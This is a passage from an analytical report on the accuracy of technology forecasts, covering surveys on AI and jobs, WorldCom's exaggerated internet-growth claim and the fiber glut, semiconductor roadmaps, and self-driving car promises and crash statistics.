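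The same firms correctly predicted that 10% to 15% of them would hire more people because of AI. Manufacturers correctly predicted that none of them would make layoffs, but their hiring forecasts were wrong. Close to 10% expected to hire fewer people and only a handful did, while 10% to 15% expected to hire more and none did, according to Liberty Street Economics.

Firms' forecasts of their AI use were more accurate than assuming no change, but their forecasts about jobs were less accurate. Repeating the August 2025 figures would have given 1% for layoffs and 12% for hiring cuts, each 3 points below what firms reported in 2026. The previous year, repeating the 10% figure for layoffs would have been off by 9 points, while the firms' own forecast was off by about 12. These firms appear to know what software they will buy but to overestimate how quickly it will let them do without people.

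### What executives and employees expect by 2028

The largest recent forecast is in *Firm Data on AI*, in which executives in four countries expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that this would mean 1.75 million fewer jobs at existing firms in those countries, where over 250 million people work.

The forecast depends on a minority of firms. Executives chose among five answers, from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. Sixty-three percent expected no effect, 18% a small decrease and 8% a large one. The researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so the firms expecting a large decrease made up more than half of the predicted cuts. If those firms expected a 15% decrease, the average decrease would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

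Expectations differed widely by country. British executives forecast a decrease of 1.4% and Americans 1.2%, about ten times the decreases each group reported for the past three years. German and Australian executives expected much smaller effects, which Yotzov and colleagues suggest may be due to stricter labor regulation. The British three-year forecast can't be very firm, since it nearly doubled in nine months, from a 0.8% decrease in the same survey in early 2025.

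The employees who expected a rise of 0.5%, about 3,000 people, were all American, so the right comparison is with American executives. That gap is 1.7 percentage points, wider than the gap with the four-country average. Executives know the budget and the hiring plans, but their forecasts may also reflect savings they hope for, and employees may prefer not to predict that their own firm will shrink.

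Yotzov and colleagues give one reason to trust the executives. In the same surveys, managers' forecasts of their firm's sales and employment a year ahead have closely matched later growth. But those forecasts covered total growth over one year, while the AI forecast covers only the part that AI causes over three years. A manager can predict that a firm will grow by 3% because it grew by 3% last year, without knowing what AI will do. Forecasts in the New York surveys, which asked about AI specifically, were much less accurate.

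The researchers asked some of the British firms that expected to employ fewer people how the decrease would happen. The firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. That fits the New York record, in which hiring cuts were much more common than layoffs. It also makes the outcome harder to measure, since official statistics don't count people whom firms decided not to hire. The researchers plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so from late 2028 they will be able to compare executives' forecasts with executives' own reports of what AI did.

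### Jobs at firms that do not exist yet

Surveys can reach only firms that are already operating. Because of this survivor effect, they leave out firms that go bankrupt and every job at firms founded later. Yotzov and colleagues note that new firms could make AI's overall effect less negative than their figure, or even positive.

American records show how large this omission can be. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used Census Bureau data to track jobs by firm age as computers spread. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while all older firms together lost nearly 1 million a year. All of the net growth of 1.8 million jobs a year therefore came from new firms.

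The effect builds up over time. Firms that existed before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978, while total employment rose by 37.4 million. A survey of every American employer at the start of that period would have forecast a large loss of jobs, even if each had predicted its own future perfectly. The jobs at new firms were not short-lived either, since each year's new firms, taken as a group, still had about 80% of their original employment five years later.

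These numbers do not show that new firms will make up for AI's effect on old ones. People start companies with or without a new technology, and most of the 2.78 million jobs a year would probably have appeared without computers. The executives' 0.7% is an estimate of AI's effect alone, so the comparable figure would be the extra jobs at firms that exist, or grow faster, because of AI. Esposito and Zhang found no difference in job flows through early 2026 between industries more and less exposed to AI, at either new or old firms. They point out that this result is equally consistent with their theory, in which new work arrives slowly, and with AI having no effect on jobs. Other research they cite finds that people are starting 10% to 20% more businesses in industries where AI makes it easier to found a company, but those studies count applications and registrations, many of which may never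 lead to a job.

Both authors work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, and their paper argues that early statistics exaggerate AI's damage to employment. Their historical figures come from public Census data, which other researchers can check. If they are right that payroll records show job cuts at old firms sooner than new jobs at new firms, the executives' forecast could look accurate for the first few years even if AI ends up creating more jobs than it removes.

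The gap affects the Future of Jobs figures more. The Forum surveys some of the world's largest and most established employers, and in 2018 it extended their plans to millions of other jobs, assuming that the mix of large and small firms would not change.

### The outsiders' forecast of 47%

If employers overestimated automation because of their own interests, forecasters outside business should have been more accurate. In the most famous outside estimate, from 2013, the Oxford academics Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored more than 600 American occupations by how easily computers could take them over. They found that 47% of jobs were in occupations at high risk within perhaps a decade or two.

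Nine years later, *Oops*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors automation, compared the scores with employment figures. The United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. By the end of 2021, employment of insurance underwriters, whom the study had rated among the most at risk, had grown by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, whom it had rated safest, had fallen by 8.9%. Across all the occupations, higher risk scores were associated with job losses, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job growth.

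Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do and did not try to forecast how many employers would automate. ITIF is therefore unfair to treat the 47% as a failed prediction that those jobs would disappear, and the growth in total employment doesn't refute the study. Their time horizon also runs to about 2033, and the comparison ended during the pandemic, which had closed many of the places where recreational therapists work. The weak correlation is better evidence against them, because even a forecast of what is technically possible should help predict which occupations shrink first.

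Frey and Osborne had no products to sell or staff to cut, but their study gave many readers the impression that automation would come much faster than it did. The New York firms gained nothing from their answers to a central bank's questionnaire, and they also expected more layoffs than they later reported. Commercial interest may have made the Forum's forecasts worse, but people with little at stake have leaned the same way, perhaps because it is easier to see that a machine can do a task than to foresee everything an employer must change before doing without the worker.

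## WorldCom's claims about internet growth

Unlike the New York firms, the American telephone company WorldCom had a great deal to gain from exaggerating growth. Its subsidiary UUNET sold capacity on the internet's backbone, the long-distance lines that link local networks, and in the late 1990s its managers said that the internet was doubling about every 100 days. John Sidgmore, UUNET's chief executive, told the Hong Kong reporter Yvonne Chan that people who weren't scared by growth of 1,000% a year didn't understand it. Chan's article, *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*, noted that Sidgmore's company would benefit enormously from such growth.

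### One source, many citations

A telecommunications trade association later traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release, according to the trade magazine Laser Focus World. That year Inktomi, a software company, published a white paper that said traffic was doubling every 100 days and quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, on the shortage of capacity. Inktomi sold software that stored copies of web pages to reduce backbone traffic, so it also gained if people thought capacity was scarce.

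In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* listed the doubling of traffic every 100 days among its examples of the internet's growth. Six pages later it attributed the estimate to UUNET, and its endnotes cite only the Inktomi paper. The Associated Press then reported the figure, citing the government. By then it had appeared in a press release, a white paper, a government report and a newspaper, and in each case it came from WorldCom. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, repeated it too. In September 2002 Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies' reports.

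Rival carriers also made the same claim. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3 Communications, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fiber supply therefore could not meet demand. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year.

### What the claim implied

A quantity that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.5-fold each year. Over four years it grows about 25,000-fold, while a quantity that doubles every year grows 16-fold.

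Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, used similar arithmetic in *Internet growth* to show that the claim could not be true. At the end of 1994, the backbone carried about 15 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that traffic by almost 17 million. Split among 500 million users, a generous estimate, it would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most people had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

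### How Coffman and Odlyzko estimated traffic

It was easier to show that WorldCom's claim was wrong than to find the correct figure, because carriers did not publish detailed data. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) used public information to estimate US internet traffic at the end of 1997. Coffman, like Odlyzko, worked at AT&T Labs.

| Evidence | Calculation | Backbone traffic (terabytes a month) |
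|---|---|---|
| Home modem users | 20 million accounts, 25 hours a month each, 5,000 bits per second, doubled to allow for offices | at least 2,000 |
| Public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to each other | 1,200 measured, assumed to be 30% of the total | 4,000 |
| Statements by MCI, a large carrier | 740 on MCI's network, assumed to be 20–30% of the total | 2,500–3,700 |

The 30% share of traffic attributed to the public exchanges was a guess based on two other guesses, that half of all traffic stayed within one carrier's network and that 40% of the rest passed through private connections. If the share was wrong, the estimate of total traffic was wrong too, but the growth rate would still be right as long as the share stayed about the same. Traffic at the public exchanges was growing by about 100% a year. For total traffic to have grown 12.5-fold in 1997 while exchange traffic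 doubled, the exchanges' share would have had to fall from 30% to below 5% in one year.

MCI's statements point to the same rate. MCI reported in press releases that it carried 250 terabytes a month in mid-1996, so its traffic tripled in 18 months, or slightly more than doubled each year. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and then an MCI employee, said in late 1997 that MCI's traffic was growing by about 100% a year. After WorldCom bought MCI in 1998, its staff included Cerf, who had publicly given the lower rate.

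Later estimates were mostly closer to Coffman and Odlyzko's rate than to WorldCom's. Odlyzko reported that the consultancy RHK put growth at about 200% a year, while J. P. Morgan and McKinsey put it close to 100% in a study that relied partly on his work. He used "doubling" loosely, to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. Even at RHK's rate, traffic would grow only 81-fold in four years.

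### Why the claim had once been roughly true

In the United States, backbone traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 112 days. Millions of people got internet access in those two years, and web browsers led them to download pictures, which use far more capacity than text. Flat-rate pricing also let them stay online longer at no extra cost. Growth may have been somewhat lower, because the 1994 figure covers only the government-funded backbone and some traffic had already moved to private ones.

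By the end of 1997 traffic had reached roughly 3,000 terabytes a month. Another year of growth at the claimed rate would have brought it to almost 19,000 by then. The Commerce Department published the claim four months later, and Coffman and Odlyzko note that the white paper behind it used no data from after 1996.

Limited capacity alone probably does not explain why traffic growth slowed in 1997. Equipment makers could not supply enough routers, and local telephone companies were slow to install lines, so customers may have wanted to send more than the network could carry. Odlyzko's data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, show what happened when capacity grew. SWITCH's link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998, when SWITCH tripled its capacity. Traffic jumped briefly and then returned to its earlier growth rate, which averaged 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. One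 university network cannot represent every user, but demand still growing at the pre-1997 rate would have filled the new capacity within six months.

### Why nobody corrected it

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the main internet backbone, and anyone could look up how much traffic it carried. Private carriers then took over and published very little traffic data. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that there had been no real data since 1995.

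In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time and summarized their answers in *Summary on Internet Traffic Growth Myths*. Those who had joined small companies late in the boom tended to believe the claim, since their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. Experienced engineers at large carriers said they had concluded by the late 1990s that it was false. They could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with them, and they heard from salespeople and suppliers which customers and equipment it was getting. The engineers were recalling their views ten years later, when everyone knew how the boom had ended, so some may have remembered more doubt than they felt.

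Genuity, a carrier, decided that publishing its doubts would hurt it. If investors believed that the internet was growing 12-fold a year, a carrier that reported a doubling would appear to be losing customers to its rivals. Some engineers kept quiet out of loyalty to their colleagues at UUNET. Others found the claim useful in budget meetings, because managers asked fewer questions about expansion if they thought traffic was growing that fast. When Odlyzko told AT&T's internet unit at the end of 2000 that traffic was only doubling each year, many people there were disappointed. Their own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so they were gaining market share, but the belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

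### Traffic or capacity?

O'Dell wrote in a November 2000 email that the traffic customers sent into UUNET's network was doubling every year, but that the network's capacity had to double about every four months to carry it. He measured capacity in gigabits per second multiplied by miles of cable. He argued that capacity had to grow faster than traffic because any computer might suddenly exchange data with any other, and the lines between them had to be ready.

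Odlyzko later accepted part of this defense. In 2010 he wrote that from 1997 to 2001 O'Dell and Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about UUNET's. At a conference in 1998, an engineer asked Sidgmore about traffic, and Sidgmore replied as if the question had been about capacity.

The defense doesn't cover everything UUNET said. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. The Commerce Department defined traffic in an endnote as the number of bits crossing the network, and WorldCom does not seem to have publicly corrected the endnote. People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom officials conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely if ever doubled every 100 days, but denied that the company had meant to mislead anyone.

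Capacity could not have kept doubling every four months for long. At that rate it would grow eightfold a year, and if traffic only doubled each year, capacity per unit of traffic would be 256 times higher after four years. UUNET's backbone did grow very quickly for a while, from fewer than 50 standard high-speed lines in mid-1996 to about 400 at the end of 1997, by Coffman and Odlyzko's count. But a company may add capacity because it overestimates demand, so its construction is not independent evidence of internet use.

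### The fiber glut

More than a dozen companies built networks in the expectation of this growth. The mistake was larger because the internet accounted for only about a tenth of the effective bandwidth of American long-distance networks at the end of 1997. Most of the rest served voice calls, which were growing by about 8% a year, and private corporate lines, which were growing by 15% to 20%. If each part had kept growing at the rate Coffman and Odlyzko estimated, total demand would have risen almost fourfold in four years. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have risen more than 2,000-fold.

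By 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fiber installed in the United States, according to figures in Dreazen's article. That percentage exaggerates the waste, since a company that has paid to dig a trench can add spare strands cheaply. Prices for capacity are better evidence of a glut. They fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about 12% of their starting level. If traffic doubled each year, a carrier whose sales grew with the market would still have lost about half its revenue. Global Crossing, 360networks, XO Communications and many others filed for bankruptcy.

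The false figure was only one of the causes. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported that some analysts blamed new carriers that had pursued growth at any cost. They pointed out that most routes between big cities were filling up and that few homes and businesses had fiber connections. Kevin Werbach, a former telecoms regulator, told Dreazen that nobody had forced companies to build so many duplicate networks. Still, the claim made it easier to raise money for those networks. It also hurt WorldCom by attracting rivals whose new networks pushed down UUNET's prices.

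WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting to accounting fraud, which was separate from the growth claim. The company had recorded billions of dollars in operating costs, mostly fees for using other carriers' networks, as long-term investments, which inflated its profits. Dreazen put the irregularities at more than $7.4 billion by September 2002. The fraud falsified past results that WorldCom's managers knew and its auditors should have checked, whereas the growth figure described a whole market that nobody was measuring, and many people who repeated it believed it. The fraud therefore doesn't prove that UUNET invented the figure, which Level 3 and AT&T also spread though they had no part in WorldCom's accounts.

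### A forecast that came true

The Commerce Department's report also contained a forecast from another company with a product to sell, the chipmaker Intel. Citing an article by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, the report said that personal computers, which then performed about 400 million instructions per second, would perform 100,000 million by 2012. Benchmark tests of fast desktop chips in 2012 measured roughly that speed.

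Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would have given about 53 million by late 2000, when Intel released the Pentium 4 with 42 million. After 29 years, the actual count was about a fifth lower than the projection, though the comparison uses one company's chips and Moore's revised rate.

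From the early 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published shared forecasts called roadmaps. They set out, up to 15 years ahead, how small the parts of a chip should be in each generation and which manufacturing problems the industry had to solve first. Each new generation requires new lenses, light sources, chemicals and measuring tools from different companies, and each of these is of little use unless the others are ready at about the same time.

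Suppose a lens maker must spend $300 million on a new machine that will earn $800 million if the chipmakers and other suppliers are ready, and nothing if they are not. The investment pays only if the chance that they will be ready is above 37.5%. A date that everyone has agreed on can raise the lens maker's estimate of that chance from, say, 30% to 70%, so it invests. The other suppliers make the same calculation, and their investments make the date realistic. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to meet the date must also try to meet or beat it. In the 1994 roadmap, chips with 180-nanometer features were due in 2001, but the industry was making them by 1999.

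Such a forecast is partly a plan, so its accuracy depends on how well companies carry out the plan as well as how well they foresaw what was possible. It also depends on physics. Roadmaps projected that processors' clock speeds would keep rising, but the speeds stalled in the mid-2000s at a few billion cycles per second because faster chips ran too hot.

Carriers also coordinated on a forecast, in effect, when they all planned for traffic to double every 100 days. Their shared belief led them to build a great deal of fiber, which was in their power, but it could not create the traffic, because that depended on what millions of customers wanted to send.

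## Promised dates and safety statistics for self-driving cars

A company that promises a self-driving car by a certain year has more control over the result than WorldCom had over internet traffic, because it designs the car and decides when to put it on the road. Even so, companies missed nearly all the dates they announced between 2016 and 2025. The same companies also publish safety statistics. An outside study has largely supported Waymo's statistics, but Tesla compares groups of cars that differ in much more than their software.

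### Promised dates

Engineers grade driving automation in levels. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within a set area and needs nobody behind the wheel. Most of the promises were for Level 4 or higher.

| Company | Date of promise | Promise | What happened |
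|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, with Renault | January 2016 | Cars that cross city intersections without the driver's help by 2020 | By 2020 Nissan sold a highway system that the driver had to supervise |
| Ford | August 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Ford never launched it |
| Tesla | October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human touch by the end of 2017 | Tesla never made the drive |
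| General Motors' Cruise | November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and closed the service after a crash in 2023 |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 3,000 robotaxis of all makes in mid-2026 |
| Waymo | May 2018 | Up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | Waymo ran several hundred and retired them in 2023 |
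| Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none until June 2025 |
| Tesla | July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a Tesla worker in each car |

Between January 2016 and September 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made at least 26 predictions about self-driving with deadlines no later than the end of 2025. Twenty-three missed their deadlines, two came partly true, and one came true in full. In the two partial cases, Tesla released a test version of its supervised software to all its North American buyers in late 2022, and it opened its Austin taxi service on time in June 2025, but with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The prediction that came true in full was met when a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to a buyer's home in June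 2025. Musk had made that prediction the same month, about a single car on a route Tesla could choose and practice.

Musk's predictions carried little information about timing, because the predicted wait stayed nearly the same from year to year. In June 2016 he said complete autonomy was less than two years away. In November 2018 he expected it the next year, and in each year from 2020 to 2023 he expected it by December. Tesla first carried passengers in Austin without a supervisor in the car in January 2026, so the 2016 forecast was at least seven and a half years too early. In September 2025 he predicted that the safety drivers would be gone by the end of the year, which was wrong by only about three weeks for the first few cars. That is weak evidence that he had become a better forecaster, since someone who predicts every year that something is about to happen will be nearly right when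 it finally does.

Tesla charges car owners for the software, so it had an obvious interest in these dates. A federal judge dismissed an investor lawsuit over them in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", meaning vague corporate optimism. Many of the statements named a year, and some also named a quantity, which makes them more specific than most companies' forecasts.

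Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, developed the driverless technology it had predicted but has deployed it on a much smaller scale than it forecast. It opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By October 2026 it was providing a little over 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of the million a day it had said its Jaguars could provide.

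The errors are all in the same direction, but like the finance chiefs' errors in 2008, they are not independent. The companies hired from the same small group of engineers, watched the same demonstrations and had reason to avoid appearing further behind than their rivals.

### The two services in late 2026

Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported in February that Waymo's service ran in six American metropolitan areas and that the company planned to launch in 20 new cities during the year. In October Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the total was 15 major American cities. If the two counts are comparable, Waymo had opened nine of the 20 planned cities with about ten weeks left in the year.

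Tesla's robotaxi service was tiny until the summer of 2026. In a June article, *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running*, the electric-car trade site Electrek reported that Musk had projected 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 and later cut the goal to about 60. In June 2026 Tesla had only 14 cars running unsupervised in all its markets, and Electrek described the fleet as shrinking. By December 4, however, Tesla had registered 1,958 vehicles for driverless use in Texas, more than Waymo had there, though a registered car may not be in use. These included 1,224 Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel. The total is about 0.2% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020.

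Tesla's shorter-term forecasts have lately missed by less. It planned to open service in seven more metropolitan areas in the first half of 2026, but had opened only two by the end of June and reached the seventh on November 9. It now runs driverless cars in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its Bay Area cars still carry safety drivers. In January, Musk forecast that Tesla would have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, that looks out of reach.

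### The companies that stopped

A comparison of Waymo and Tesla in 2026 leaves out the companies that gave up. Uber wanted to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its own driverless fleet. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and in December 2020 Uber announced a deal to hand its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora. Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

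Waymo was several years late and then succeeded, but of Waymo, Nissan, Ford, General Motors, Uber and Tesla, only two carry passengers without a driver, and neither does so at the scale or by the date it promised. Looking only at companies that succeeded also leaves out part of the safety record. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles when one of them killed somebody, whereas American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. A single death is too few to give Uber a reliable rate, but it belongs in any account of how safe companies' early driverless cars were, and Waymo's statistics do not include it.

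### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's managers have said that a car using Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Musk has presented a chart showing 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to examine these claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation and describes four problems with the calculation.

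Tesla counted only the crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag. For other cars, it used a federal count of crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed away, which includes many milder ones. If airbags went off in half of the crashes that ended with a tow, this method would make one group of cars appear to crash half as often as an identical group. The government also publishes a count of airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used.

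The average Tesla is also much newer than the average car on American roads, and new cars from many manufacturers have automatic braking and other features that prevent crashes or make them less severe. Some of the difference that Tesla credits to its software would therefore appear if it compared any new car with the national average.

Tesla counts a crash against its driving software only if the software was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's crash reports use 30 seconds. If the car drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes over eight seconds before hitting it, only NHTSA's rule includes the crash. The longer window will also include some crashes that the driver caused alone, so neither count is exactly right, but the shorter window favors Tesla.

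Finally, Tesla learns of crashes from data that its cars transmit. A car may send nothing if the crash destroys the transmitter or happens where there is no signal. The missing crashes will tend to be the worst ones, and the senators cite reports that cars sent no data in several fatal crashes.

Small distortions can combine into a large apparent advantage. If the airbag count halves Tesla's rate, newer cars crash 20% less often and the last two problems leave out 10% of crashes, Tesla's cars would show 64% fewer crashes than the average car even if the software made no difference. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody outside Tesla can replace them with real ones because the company holds the data. The senators' case therefore shows that the claimed advantage is too large, but not that the software is worse than a human driver.

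Road type can distort the comparison even more. Suppose a car crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million miles on city streets, whether software or a person is driving. If 90% of the software's miles are on highways but only 30% of the person's are, the software will appear to crash 58% less often.

Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, measured this effect for Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data*. Tesla's published figures implied that cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with only automatic safety features switched on. After Goodall adjusted for how much of each group's driving was on freeways, the advantage shrank to 10%. He could not compare Teslas directly with the general public's cars, because Tesla's reports did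 not make clear how severe a crash had to be to count. He estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise its reported crash rates by 11%. The two adjustments apply to different comparisons, so they cannot simply be combined into one figure.

Tesla continued to publish Autopilot figures of this kind. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) cites Tesla's report for the third quarter of 2025, which gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 963,000 miles without it. This ratio of 6.6 to 1 is weak evidence about Autopilot unless highway miles are separated out.

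The same effect can make Tesla look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that crashes involving Full Self-Driving have lately risen faster than miles, and that the share of those miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in under a year. City streets have more crashes per mile, so the overall crash rate would have risen somewhat even if the software had stayed just as safe on each kind of road.

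### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 assistance. NHTSA publishes these reports, and most outside checks on self-driving cars start from them. The reports include the city, the speed, the severity of any injury, who or what was operating the car, and a short narrative by the company.

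The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove or how many cars they have, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA says it has not adjusted the data for exposure, and it describes the order as an early-warning system for defects that was not meant to rank companies. The senators want the agency to collect data on mileage, road type and operating conditions, and to require companies to submit the method behind any safety claim they publish.

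The reports also leave out incidents that don't involve a collision. Grzelewski reported that federal regulators are investigating many cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In April 2026, five Waymos blocked emergency crews during a shooting, according to a local news report that the senators cite.

Companies can also keep parts of a report secret. Tesla marked the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information until May 2026, when it released 17 of them. Electrek found that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes, many of which involved inattentive drivers hitting a Tesla from behind or scraping its side. The secrecy had mostly hidden facts in Tesla's favor, but it had also made mistakes harder to spot. Gioino notes that Tesla first reported a July 2025 collision as property damage only, then revised the report to add that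 someone had gone to the hospital.

The narrative in a company's crash report can leave out important facts, as Cruise's did in 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the collision but did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise had not shown it the whole video either, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

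A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It said staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had not pointed out what it showed. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. It also admitted filing a false report in a settlement with federal prosecutors, and paid a $500,000 fine.

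The reporting system recorded the crash, but a crash count would have missed the most important fact, that the robotaxi had made the injuries worse by moving on its own. Officials learned this from a camera, rescue workers and a second agency. When a company reports a crash on an empty street, far fewer people can contradict it.

### A crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin from the start of the service in June 2025 to mid-January 2026. Gioino, following an estimate by Electrek, divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 and got one crash per 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would be about four crashes over the same distance. The other common benchmark, one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, would give fewer than two.

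Fourteen crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If crashes occur at random, a fleet that averages anywhere from about 8 to 23 crashes over that distance could easily have had 14, so the true rate is probably between one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000. Even one crash per 105,000 miles is more than twice the benchmark rate of one per 229,000, so bad luck does not explain the gap.

The definition of a crash may explain it. Companies must report minor contacts that most drivers would never tell anyone about. Of the last five crashes in the Austin count, one was between a bus and a stationary Tesla, and three were collisions at 4 miles an hour or less. An independent study of Level 4 cars found that a reasonable person would, or might, tell the police about only 22% of their reported crashes. If that share holds for Tesla, about three of the 14 crashes would meet that standard. The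 same study estimated that human drivers in Waymo's cities have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles.

| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To mid-January 2026, monitors on board: all reports | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
| The same, if 22% were police-reportable | 3 | 800,000 | 267,000 | 91,000–1.3 million |
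| Driverless, to September 2026: all reports | 24 | nearly 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |
| The same, if 22% were police-reportable | 5 | nearly 2 million | 400,000 | 170,000–1.2 million |

On the narrower definition, the early figures are consistent with the robotaxis crashing anywhere from less than a fifth as often as human drivers to well over twice as often. Paid miles leave out trips between customers, so the cars drove farther, and crashed less often per mile, than the figures suggest. But in the first period a safety monitor sat in each car and presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have crashed more often.

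The later figures come from Motorhead's count of federal reports, which has 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars seem to have become safer, although Motorhead's headline reported a decline in safety. They had nine crashes from May to July and 15 in August and September, but Tesla had logged only a little over 380,000 driverless miles by late July. Their crash rate fell from roughly one per 45,000 miles to roughly one per 100,000. With so few crashes, part of that improvement could be luck.

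Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported that Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" when it announced the July mileage. Motorhead counted about six crashes involving the cars by the end of June. Tesla's claim may still be true, depending on what "notable" means. Even if it is, it would not prove much, because human drivers with a rate of one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles would have a 21% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

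Since then crash reports have accumulated quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counted 36 in October, up from 22 in July. Five involved a remote operator, a person who drives the car over a data link when the software is stuck. In August one of them hit a parked SUV in Dallas at 0.4 miles an hour, and another hit a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mile an hour. Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data include only collisions, so a takeover that went well would not appear. Motorhead makes a fairer comparison with Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 describe no remote operator driving at the time.

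Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, also reports eight Cybercab crashes, four in driverless cars and four in cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Most happened at low speed, but one happened at 53 miles an hour, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA has separately opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) sets out the agency's plan to examine the data behind it, including Tesla's judgments that some standards do not apply to a car without pedals or mirrors.

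### Waymo's figures and an outside check

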